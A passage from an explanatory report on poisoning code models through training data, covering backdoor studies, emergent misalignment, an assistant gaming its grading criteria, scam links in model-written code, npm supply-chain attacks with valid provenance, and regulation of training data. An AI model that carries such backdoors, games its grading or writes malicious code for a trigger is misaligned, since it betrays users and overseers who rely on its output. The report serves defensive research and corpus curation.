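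Hu and colleagues had clearer evidence that larger models are more vulnerable. With the same training text and the more effective cue, the attack's average success rate rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. They expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable, but the largest model they tested had 4 billion parameters.

### Experiments on code models

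Researchers were poisoning code models well before the 250-document study. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment that made models recommend insecure encryption. Most later studies poisoned more than 1% of the training samples. Wang and colleagues considered this unrealistic, because 1% of a widely used collection of about 500,000 Java functions is about 5,000 samples.

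Wang and colleagues therefore tried much smaller amounts of poisoned code on three small models, which they fine-tuned to summarise code. They assumed an attacker who could change only the training data, like someone who poisons a repository. In Tran and colleagues' experiment, the attacker fine-tunes a coding model to write vulnerable code, then publishes the model as safe. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tests how well a coding agent's backdoor survives further training on clean data.

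| Experiment | Poisoned material | Success with the cue | Behaviour without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning | 20 of 300,000 samples | More than 80% | Little affected in earlier research |
| Tran and colleagues, fine-tuning by the attacker | A purpose-made set of about 19,800 samples | Vulnerable code in up to 95% of cases | Less than 6% worse on two coding tests |
| *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, fine-tuning | 2,500 of 5,000 records of an agent's work | 100% before clean training | No false activations in 100 tests of the larger model |
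| Hu and colleagues, pretraining | 0.1% of the training text | 50.9% per try | No loss on ordinary tests |

The success rates are not directly comparable, because making a model repeat a fixed sentence is much easier than making it write working code with a particular weakness. Wang and colleagues' result is the most worrying for a corpus builder, because their 20 poisoned samples made up only about 0.007% of the training set. But the researchers were fine-tuning small models for one narrow task.

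The attack's success in that study also depended on the developer's training choices. With 0.05% of the samples poisoned, one model's backdoor worked more than 30% of the time if the developer updated the model after every example, but never worked if the updates came after larger batches.

Maintainers have no influence over the attack that Tran and colleagues describe, because the attacker controls the whole training process. Developers who download a finished model from a stranger take a similar risk to those who install an unfamiliar package. In the Microsoft report *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned models can both lead coding agents to run malicious code.

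None of the four experiments pretrained a code model on a corpus of repositories containing a known amount of poisoned code. Doing so would be the most direct test of what happens when maintainers miss some of it.

### Insecure code and behaviour beyond code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on insecure code could make them give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in general.

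Insecure code in ordinary repositories may not have the same effect. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a concentrated set of insecure examples, whereas a pretraining corpus mixes such code with a vast amount of other material. The finding matters more for the small datasets that developers use in later training. If such a dataset contains many insecure solutions, the model may have problems that testing its code would not reveal.

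Later research looked for ways to prevent this. One method is inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model associates it with the request and behaves normally otherwise. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested this method on examples of an assistant gaming its grading criteria.

When all 970 training examples showed this behaviour, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the training instruction, about as often as before training. When only 20% of the examples showed it and the rest were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction, the rate stayed about the same as before training. The method therefore protected ordinary users in this test, but the model could still misbehave in situations resembling its training.

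Emergent misalignment may also explain an odd result from a deployed model. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of ordinary tests. The rate was 27.2% when its instructions mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, a detail that should have made no difference to the task.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have made it associate certain subjects with negative behaviour, but CrowdStrike could not check this because it had no access to the training data.

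The difference is also uncertain. Each of the 121 combinations of context and subject produced only 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers. With so many combinations, a few would probably look unusual by chance, although CrowdStrike found several statistically significant differences. An AI model assessed the code and agreed with a human reviewer about whether it was vulnerable in 91% of a sample of 85 answers.

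### Why malware counts and the 250 documents can't be compared

BigCode's scan removed 59,442 files from The Stack v2, or 0.009% of the total. That is almost 240 times the 250 documents in the study by Souly and colleagues. If the two numbers measured the same thing, a model trained on the unscanned files could have had hundreds of backdoors.

The 250 documents all trained the model to make the same connection between a cue and a response. The malware came from many authors, who used different languages and techniques to attack the people who ran it. A model may learn something about writing password stealers from a thousand unrelated examples, but those examples have no shared cue for it to learn.

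Preliminary tests by Tran and colleagues support this distinction. They first fine-tuned on vulnerable code from open-source projects, but this didn't reliably produce the behaviour they wanted, because the code was of poor quality and the programs did too many different things. Examples designed to teach one behaviour worked better.

Uncoordinated bad data can still make a model worse in general, but then the share seems to matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a model's perplexity on clean text rose when they corrupted part of its training data. The relative increase, Δ, approximately followed the formula

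Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. If a is 1, halving the poisoned share halves the damage. If a is 2, it cuts the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues proved that a should normally be 2 when the model responds smoothly to small amounts of poison, but the values they measured were not whole numbers. They explain the difference mainly with a simplified mathematical model, which may not describe large code models well.

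For any positive a, however, the same amount of poison does less damage as the corpus grows. A larger corpus should therefore reduce the general harm from stray bad data, even if it doesn't protect against a coordinated backdoor.

A single repository could hold all 250 poisoned documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens each, so their presence doesn't mean that 250 maintainers failed to notice an attack. Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen material into the training data, not producing enough of it.

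Counts of known malware can make the danger to models look too large or too small. Most of the counted files probably could never have created a backdoor in a model. A small coordinated set of files could create one but might not be counted at all.

### What filtering and later training remove

If a fixed number of poisoned files is enough to change a model, a filter has to reduce the attacker's files below that number. The share it has to catch depends on how many poisoned files reach it, not on the size of the corpus. In the gibberish experiment, 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough. To leave only 100, a filter would have to catch 90% of 1,000 poisoned files, or 99% of 10,000.

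Existing filters may fall far short of this. Wang and colleagues tested a common defence that looks for unusual patterns in how a model represents its training samples. It had worked against larger amounts of poison in earlier research, but it found none of the poisoned samples at the lowest rates. Hu and colleagues also expect filtering to be difficult, because their more effective documents contained little that a filter could recognise. They think checking an agent's commands before they run is more practical.

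Judging each example separately can also be misleading. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German after a cue, but it never did. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German in 72% of tests with the cue and never without it.

The researchers' explanation is that a model trained only on the poisoned examples could not learn whether the behaviour belonged to the cue or to the task, because every example contained both. The clean examples contained the task without the cue, so the model could learn the difference. Unrelated clean data alone did not have this effect. A corpus builder who tests a suspicious batch by training a model only on that batch could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

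Removing duplicates would reduce 250 nearly identical poisoned files to one, but it would not help against files that have little text in common. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much removing duplicates weakens a backdoor in a code model.

Training on clean data after the poisoning has produced mixed results:

- Souly and colleagues gave a model a backdoor that made it switch languages, then continued pretraining on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned and clean data earlier.
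- In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, fine-tuning on 5,000 clean records of successful programming work reduced a backdoor's success from 100% to 40% in one coding agent and 49% in a smaller one. A backdoor designed to last still worked in 80% and 74% of cases.
- The strongest backdoor in the study by Hu and colleagues hardly changed during later training. It succeeded on 92.0% of requests after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

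Later training may even make a backdoor usable. In the last study, the average success rate for the same model was only 30.2% before that training, probably because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. A developer who tests only the pretrained model could miss a backdoor that appears once the model is trained as an agent.

Developers have one advantage over attackers. Anthropic notes that attackers must choose their poisoned samples first, and developers can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

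### Evidence from deployed models

No deployed code model is publicly known to have picked up a backdoor from public repositories. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears and outsiders can rarely check the training data.

In *Poison in the Pipeline* (2025), Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator claim that material planted on GitHub taught DeepSeek-R1 to ignore its safety rules. But they inferred this from the model's answers, and the case did not involve harmful code.

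In a stronger case, from November 2024, a ChatGPT user asked for a program to trade cryptocurrency. The program sent the private key for the user's digital wallet to a scam site, and the user lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scammers had promoted the site's false documentation on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other platforms.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether this was an isolated case. They used the contents of known scam sites to write ordinary-looking programming requests, and gave these requests to four models from 2024. On average, 4.24% of the resulting programs contained a malicious web address. They then gave seven models released in 2025 a set of 1,377 requests that had produced malicious code from all four earlier models. The newer models produced malicious code in 12.9% to 47.3% of cases.

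Neither range measures how often ordinary users receive malicious code, because the first set of requests came from scam sites and the second contained only requests that had already caused problems. Chen and colleagues conclude that scam material had contaminated the training data. Their conclusion is plausible because they excluded web searches and different companies' models made the same kind of mistake, but they could not trace an answer to a particular training document.

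These models didn't need a secret cue to produce the scam links, so the links were not a backdoor in the usual sense. The scammers may also have been targeting only people who read the false documentation. Even so, the scam resembles the poisoning experiments more closely than most malware does, because many pages repeated the same false information about one service.

A filter based on lists of known scam sites would have missed some of the material. The models also produced addresses that were not on the researchers' original lists, and the maintainers of one major list later confirmed 62 of them as scams. Code reviewers could have missed such material too, because a program that contacts an unfamiliar website looks normal unless the reviewer knows who runs the site.

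## What provenance records prove and what the rules require

Chen and colleagues could not trace the scam links in model-generated code back to particular training documents. Tracing them requires provenance records, and each kind of record proves something different.

### What each record proves

*Signed commits* identify the key used to sign a particular version of the code. The signature covers the files, the author's name, the date and the link to earlier commits, so changing any of these invalidates it. This is why the forged commit at antd-img-crop had no "Verified" badge.

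A signature does not show who used the key. In *Claimed or Attested?*, Mockus (2026) examined the signatures in World of Code, a research collection of 5.87 billion public commits. In 32,192 cases, one key signed for two names that an existing database treated as different people. About 72% of these pairs had nothing else in common, so those pairs were probably different people sharing a key.

Many signatures come from the hosting service instead of the developer. GitHub uses its own key to sign the edits and merges that people make on its website. This signature shows that the change went through GitHub, but it would look the same if a thief had logged in to the maintainer's account.

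*Build attestations* describe how a release file was made. PyPI's attestations can link a file to a repository, an automated release process and the exact commit (PyPI, 2024). PyPI checks each attestation on upload and rejects any it cannot verify. Both PyPI and npm rely on Sigstore, a set of signing services that issues short-lived certificates and records each signature in a public log, so maintainers don't have to guard a permanent key. SLSA defines what a build attestation should contain and how well the build service must resist tampering.

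A build attestation describes the release file, so it is of little use to a corpus builder who copies main branches. SLSA's *Source* sets separate requirements for repositories, in four levels. From level 2, a project must keep a continuous history, which rules out force-pushes, and the hosting service must issue a record for each new version. At level 4, two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch, except changes by approved bots.

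A corpus builder would need level 4 records to select reviewed code automatically. Code approved by two sock puppets whom the project trusted could still earn such a record. SLSA also covers a project's versions only from the day the project adopts the rules, so most code now in training corpora could not get a level 4 record without a new review.

Software Heritage identifiers show exactly which content somebody used. A program calculates the identifier from the content, so two identical files have the same one even if their names or locations differ. Changing a single character produces a different identifier. ISO's *SoftWare Hash IDentifier (SWHID) Specification V1.2* made the format an international standard in April 2025. The format also covers folders, commits, releases and whole repositories. According to Software Heritage's *SoftWare Hash IDentifier (SWHID)*, the archive uses these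 identifiers for more than 50 billion items. The identifiers don't show who wrote a file or whether it is safe.

*Bills of materials* list the parts of a product. Software companies already use them to record which open-source packages a program contains, and in May 2026 the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published a version for AI systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* describes seven groups of entries in it, one of which covers the identity and origin of datasets. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that the entries also include hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's content, as Software Heritage's identifiers are.

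A dataset's name and hash would prove which copy a developer used. To find a particular file in it, the developer would also need the dataset's file index.

### How many projects use them

Published adoption figures range from under 1% to over 50%, largely because researchers counted different things. Sharma and Kancherla (2025), in *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub*, excluded bots and edits made on GitHub's website to see how often developers sign their own work. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, checked the latest release of each package on npm, PyPI and the main registries for Rust and Ruby. PyPI (2025) counted uploads instead of packages, and Santos-Grueiro looked only at packages with regular releases.

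| Record | Share that has it | Counted among |
|---|---|---|
| Signed commit | 17.6% | All commits in World of Code (Mockus) |
| Signed commit, without bots and web edits | About 10% | Commits in 60 leading GitHub repositories (Sharma and Kancherla) |
| Personal signing key | 0.74% | 62.6 million authors (Mockus) |
| Build attestation | 2.0% to 6.6% | Packages on four registries (Solarin and colleagues) |
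| Build attestation | 17% | Uploads to PyPI in 2025 (PyPI) |
| Build attestation | 51.4% | Popular npm packages with regular releases (Santos-Grueiro) |
| Build attestation | 25.9% | Randomly chosen npm packages with regular releases (Santos-Grueiro) |

About half of the authors in World of Code had no signed commits. Nearly all the rest had only signatures from shared keys such as GitHub's. Sharma and Kancherla also found that developers had signed 28% of the commits in security projects but less than 3% in machine-learning projects.

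Low adoption makes a missing record hard to interpret. If a project has always signed its commits, an unsigned one is suspicious, but in most projects it is normal. The package installer pnpm has an optional rule that refuses a release if an earlier release of the same package had stronger evidence of origin. Santos-Grueiro tested it on the census of attacked npm packages. Only 17.5% of them had any such evidence before the attack, so the rule could not have protected the others.

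The rule also blocked legitimate releases. With it switched on, pnpm could not install the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages. A single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand caused 14 of these failures.

### Checking a release against its source

An attestation records which commit a release came from, but users still have to trust that the release matches that commit. They can check this most directly by rebuilding the release from the repository and comparing the result with the published files. This could have exposed the script in xz's release files that activated the backdoor.

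Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild about 34,000 packages from source and compared the results with the published files, using only public information and ignoring harmless differences such as file dates. For npm packages without attestations, they found the right commit and got the build to run 51% of the time. Of those rebuilds, 53% matched the published file, so about 27% of the packages passed overall. The Rust registry had the highest rate, about 65%, partly because its packages usually record the commit they came from.

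Most of the mismatches the researchers investigated had innocent causes, such as a newer version of a build tool. A corpus builder who accepted only matching packages would lose nearly three-quarters of this npm sample, mostly for reasons unrelated to security.

Packages with attestations passed more often, but the attestations themselves account for little of the difference. When the researchers ignored them and guessed the commit from other clues, the share of the same packages that passed changed by less than four percentage points. Projects that publish attestations apparently have tidier release processes. In some cases the attestation named the wrong commit, because the release process had edited the code and saved a new commit after starting.

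### Valid provenance on malicious releases

On 28 August 2026, an attacker published ten malicious versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen, an npm package with about 671,000 downloads a month. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026) reports that the attacker stole no passwords or tokens. The project's automated system for publishing trial versions of proposed changes did not check who was requesting publication. The attacker used two pull requests to make the project's own release system publish code that no maintainer had accepted.

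The first version appeared shortly after 20:00 UTC, and a researcher raised the alarm publicly 18 minutes later. The attacker published five more versions in the next two and a half minutes. npm no longer offered any of them after about 23:11. Two of the ten versions were test runs without the main malicious program.

All ten had valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The records correctly stated that the project's release process had built the files (Sharma, 2026, *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow*). A user who checked them would have learned where the files came from, but not what the person behind them intended. npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that provenance "does not guarantee the package has no malicious code".

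An earlier case occurred in May 2026, when attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building websites. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls this the first documented attack on npm with valid provenance. A similar attack on 32 Red Hat packages followed in June, according to getcommit.dev's *OIDC Provenance Didn’t Save TanStack or Red Hat*.

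Santos-Grueiro found that attackers had published 119 of the 4,229 malicious versions in the census, just under 3%, through a project's own automated release process. That share could grow as more projects adopt attestations, because attackers will then have more reason to break into the release process than to steal a token.

In the August attack, the malicious code was in the attacker's pull requests and the npm releases, but it never entered the main branch. A corpus built from main branches would not have contained it, but one built from npm packages collected that evening would have, even if the collector had kept only packages with valid provenance.

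npm has since added a check that might have stopped the attack. Maintainers can have new versions wait in a staging area until a person approves them with a second proof of identity. Since September 2026, nobody can approve a staged version until a malware scan has finished, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). A project has to choose staging for this to help, and an attacker who controls a maintainer's account and second factor could still approve the release.

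Provenance is more useful after an attack. In 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition. Martin-Jones's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* describes how investigators used the package's attestations to work out what had happened. Someone who has already trained a model has to carry out a similar investigation.

### Recalling a file after training

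Suppose a developer copies a repository in March and trains a model on it in May. In September, researchers report that someone added three poisoned files to the repository in January to give models a backdoor. The developer has to find the files, keep them out of the next corpus and decide whether the model is still safe to use.

Searching for the repository's name may not be enough. If other repositories contained the same files, deduplication may have left only a copy credited to one of them. The developer therefore needs an identifier for each file's content as well as its repository, commit and path. The commit also shows whether the copy dates from before or after the attack, which matters if somebody rewrote the repository's history.

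Exact identifiers miss altered copies. Tu and colleagues kept about half of the files in each group of near-duplicates, so several versions of a poisoned file could have stayed in their corpus. They also cleaned many files, for instance by rewriting licence notices and removing passwords. Cleaning changes a file's identifier, so the developer needs a record of both the original and the new one.

Tu and colleagues also had an AI model turn selected files, possibly including the poisoned ones, into about 150 billion tokens of programming exercises. An exercise based on a poisoned file might repeat the harmful pattern in new words, and only a link back to the source file would show where the pattern came from.

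| Task | What the developer must have recorded |
|---|---|
| Find the files | Each file's repository, commit, path and content identifier |
| Find copies | Which files were duplicates or near-duplicates, and their identifiers before and after cleaning |
| Find material made from them | The source file of each AI-written example |
| Clean the next corpus | A permanent list of blocked files, with the originals kept for comparison |
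| Judge the model | Which training runs used each document, at what stage and how often, with saved versions of the model from before and after |

Suppose the search finds 20 documents, made up of the three original files, five altered copies and 12 exercises. Blocking them by identifier would keep them out of the next corpus, but the developer should also compare new files with them in case somebody uploads another altered version. If the repository's owner was the attacker, it would be sensible to drop everything else in it too, but if the owner was a victim, the developer could go back to the last clean commit.

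How much the 20 documents matter depends on whether the model saw them in pretraining or fine-tuning. The gibberish attack by Souly and colleagues failed with 100 documents in pretraining, which is mildly reassuring, but Wang and colleagues needed only 20 samples in fine-tuning. Without a record of the training stage, the developer could not tell which result was the better guide. Neither result gives a safe limit for other models and behaviours.

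The developer should then test the finished model, not just the pretrained one, with the suspected cue and compare it with a version saved before training on the poisoned documents. If the tests reveal a backdoor, the surest remedy is to retrain from the earlier version without those documents. If nobody knows the cue, finding no backdoor is weaker evidence that the model is clean.

The Stack v3 and the archive that Tu and colleagues built already contain some of the necessary records. The archive keeps each file's content, path, repository and commit. Developers who train on these datasets can find affected files if they also record which parts they used.

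Public warnings do not always contain the details such a search needs. OSV's *MAL-2026-15494* (2026), the entry for the August attack in a public database of vulnerabilities and malware, appeared about three hours after the first malicious version. It identifies an npm package, but searching a corpus of GitHub code requires a list of repositories, commits and files. Evidence can also disappear when a project removes content from its history. According to SLSA, later commits then get new identifiers, and other people may no longer be able to look up the version they copied.

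### What the rules require

None of the main laws or official guidelines on training data requires developers to record where each file came from or to show that anyone reviewed it. Most of the laws were written to address copyright, privacy or product security.

| Rule or guidance | Binding | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, summary of training content | Yes | Applies to new models since 2 August 2025, and to older ones from 2 August 2027 |
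| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | No | Published on 10 July 2025 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Manufacturers have had to report attacks since 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027 |
| California's training-data law, AB 2013 | Yes | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| *AI Data Security*, from US and allied agencies | No | Published on 22 May 2025 |
| G7 bill of materials for AI | No | Published in May 2026 |

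The EU AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of the content used for training. This applies even to open models, which are exempt from some of the Act's other paperwork. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its template for the summary asks developers to name large public datasets and list the websites that supplied the most scraped content. A developer that crawled millions of repositories could therefore list them under a single address, github.com.

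The code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that follow it give regulators more detail on request, including how they obtained and selected data and what they did to detect unsuitable sources. They do not have to publish this information, which still covers types of sources rather than single files.

Another part of the AI Act explicitly requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to take measures against data poisoning where appropriate. It leaves the choice of measures to the developer. The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

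The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. It sets lighter duties for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that support software intended for commercial use. Volunteers who only contribute to a project are not stewards. From December 2027, stewards must have a written security policy, cooperate with authorities and report certain attacks and vulnerabilities, but they cannot be fined for breaking these rules.

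Stewards may respond by encouraging more review, which would also help anyone who trains on their projects' code. But the Act does not require them to review every change. The bill of materials it requires from manufacturers covers the software in their products, so it would not show what data a model was trained on.

California's law requires developers of generative AI to publish a general description of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate amount of data, when they collected it, and whether they cleaned it. A developer can comply without saying which repositories it used. In December 2025, the AI company xAI sued to overturn the law, and in March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend it.

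*AI Data Security*, by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, comes closest to what a recall needs. It advises developers to track where data came from, use hashes to detect changes, and keep a signed log that nobody can edit undetected. It treats poisoned data as one of three main risks. The guidance is voluntary, and it focuses much more on protecting data than on whether a knowledgeable person has read the data.

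The G7's bill of materials is also optional. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, presents it as guidance on what people can reasonably expect and says it will probably change as AI develops. A bill of materials can treat a whole dataset as one item, so a developer could fill it in correctly and still be unable to find a poisoned file.

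### Choosing a policy

A corpus builder worried about poisoned code could accept only reviewed projects, demand provenance for every file, or collect broadly and scan the results. Demanding provenance can mean either recording where each file came from or rejecting files their authors have not signed.

| Policy | Data lost | Work for volunteers | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed projects only | Probably most repositories | High, especially for people who work alone | Disloyal or careless reviewers |
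| Signed files only | Most code, since about 82% of commits are unsigned | Moderate to high | Malicious authors with valid signatures |
| Builder records each file's origin | None | None | Poisoned files stay in until somebody reports them |
| Broad collection with scanning | Very little | Almost none | Planted vulnerabilities and code aimed at models |

Accepting only reviewed projects would do the most to keep out attackers who publish in their own repositories, but no builder of a large open corpus is known to apply this rule to ordinary source files. In software security, *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) makes a related proposal for collections of software components that people have certified, with secure records of their origin. It does not propose using these collections as training data.

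Requiring review would exclude a lot of data, because most of the repositories that Hugging Face downloaded had probably never had a closed pull request. Many of these are homework and abandoned experiments that a model may not need, but they also include good work by lone maintainers, who would have to find a second person or be left out. They might not mind being left out, since they gain little from being in a corpus. Attackers would have a stronger incentive to get in, and they could approve one another's changes.

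Requiring signatures is harder to justify because it would discard most honest code and keep code from any attacker who had set up a key. npm, PyPI and Sigstore promote signing for good reasons, mainly to protect users from stolen tokens and altered releases, but even for that purpose it creates work. The OpenJS Foundation supports trusted publishing, which lets a project's release process publish without a stored token, but does not consider it ready for critical projects, partly because many maintainers have hundreds of packages and must set each one up by hand.

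Broad collection with scanning is closest to what BigCode did for The Stack v2. It keeps nearly all the data and requires no work from maintainers. Waiting a short time before training would make it safer, since PyPI dealt with 92% of malware reports within a day in 2025. However, a report may come long after the upload. The main weakness is that scanners would probably miss a planted vulnerability, or 250 harmless-looking files that contain the same trigger.

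Recording each file's origin does not block poisoned code by itself, but it makes later corrections possible and takes none of the maintainers' time. *AI Data Security* recommends this kind of tracking, and Tu and colleagues have shown that it is practical on a large scale. A builder can combine it with any of the other policies. The case for combining it with broad scanning is strongest in pretraining, where stricter rules would exclude the most data.

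Fine-tuning is different because the datasets are much smaller and a few poisoned examples can have a large effect. A developer with 5,000 examples could pay people to review them all in about 830 hours, at ten minutes each. The work would fall on the company that benefits from the model instead of on volunteers, and the reviewers could look for material aimed at models, which a project's maintainers have little reason to do.
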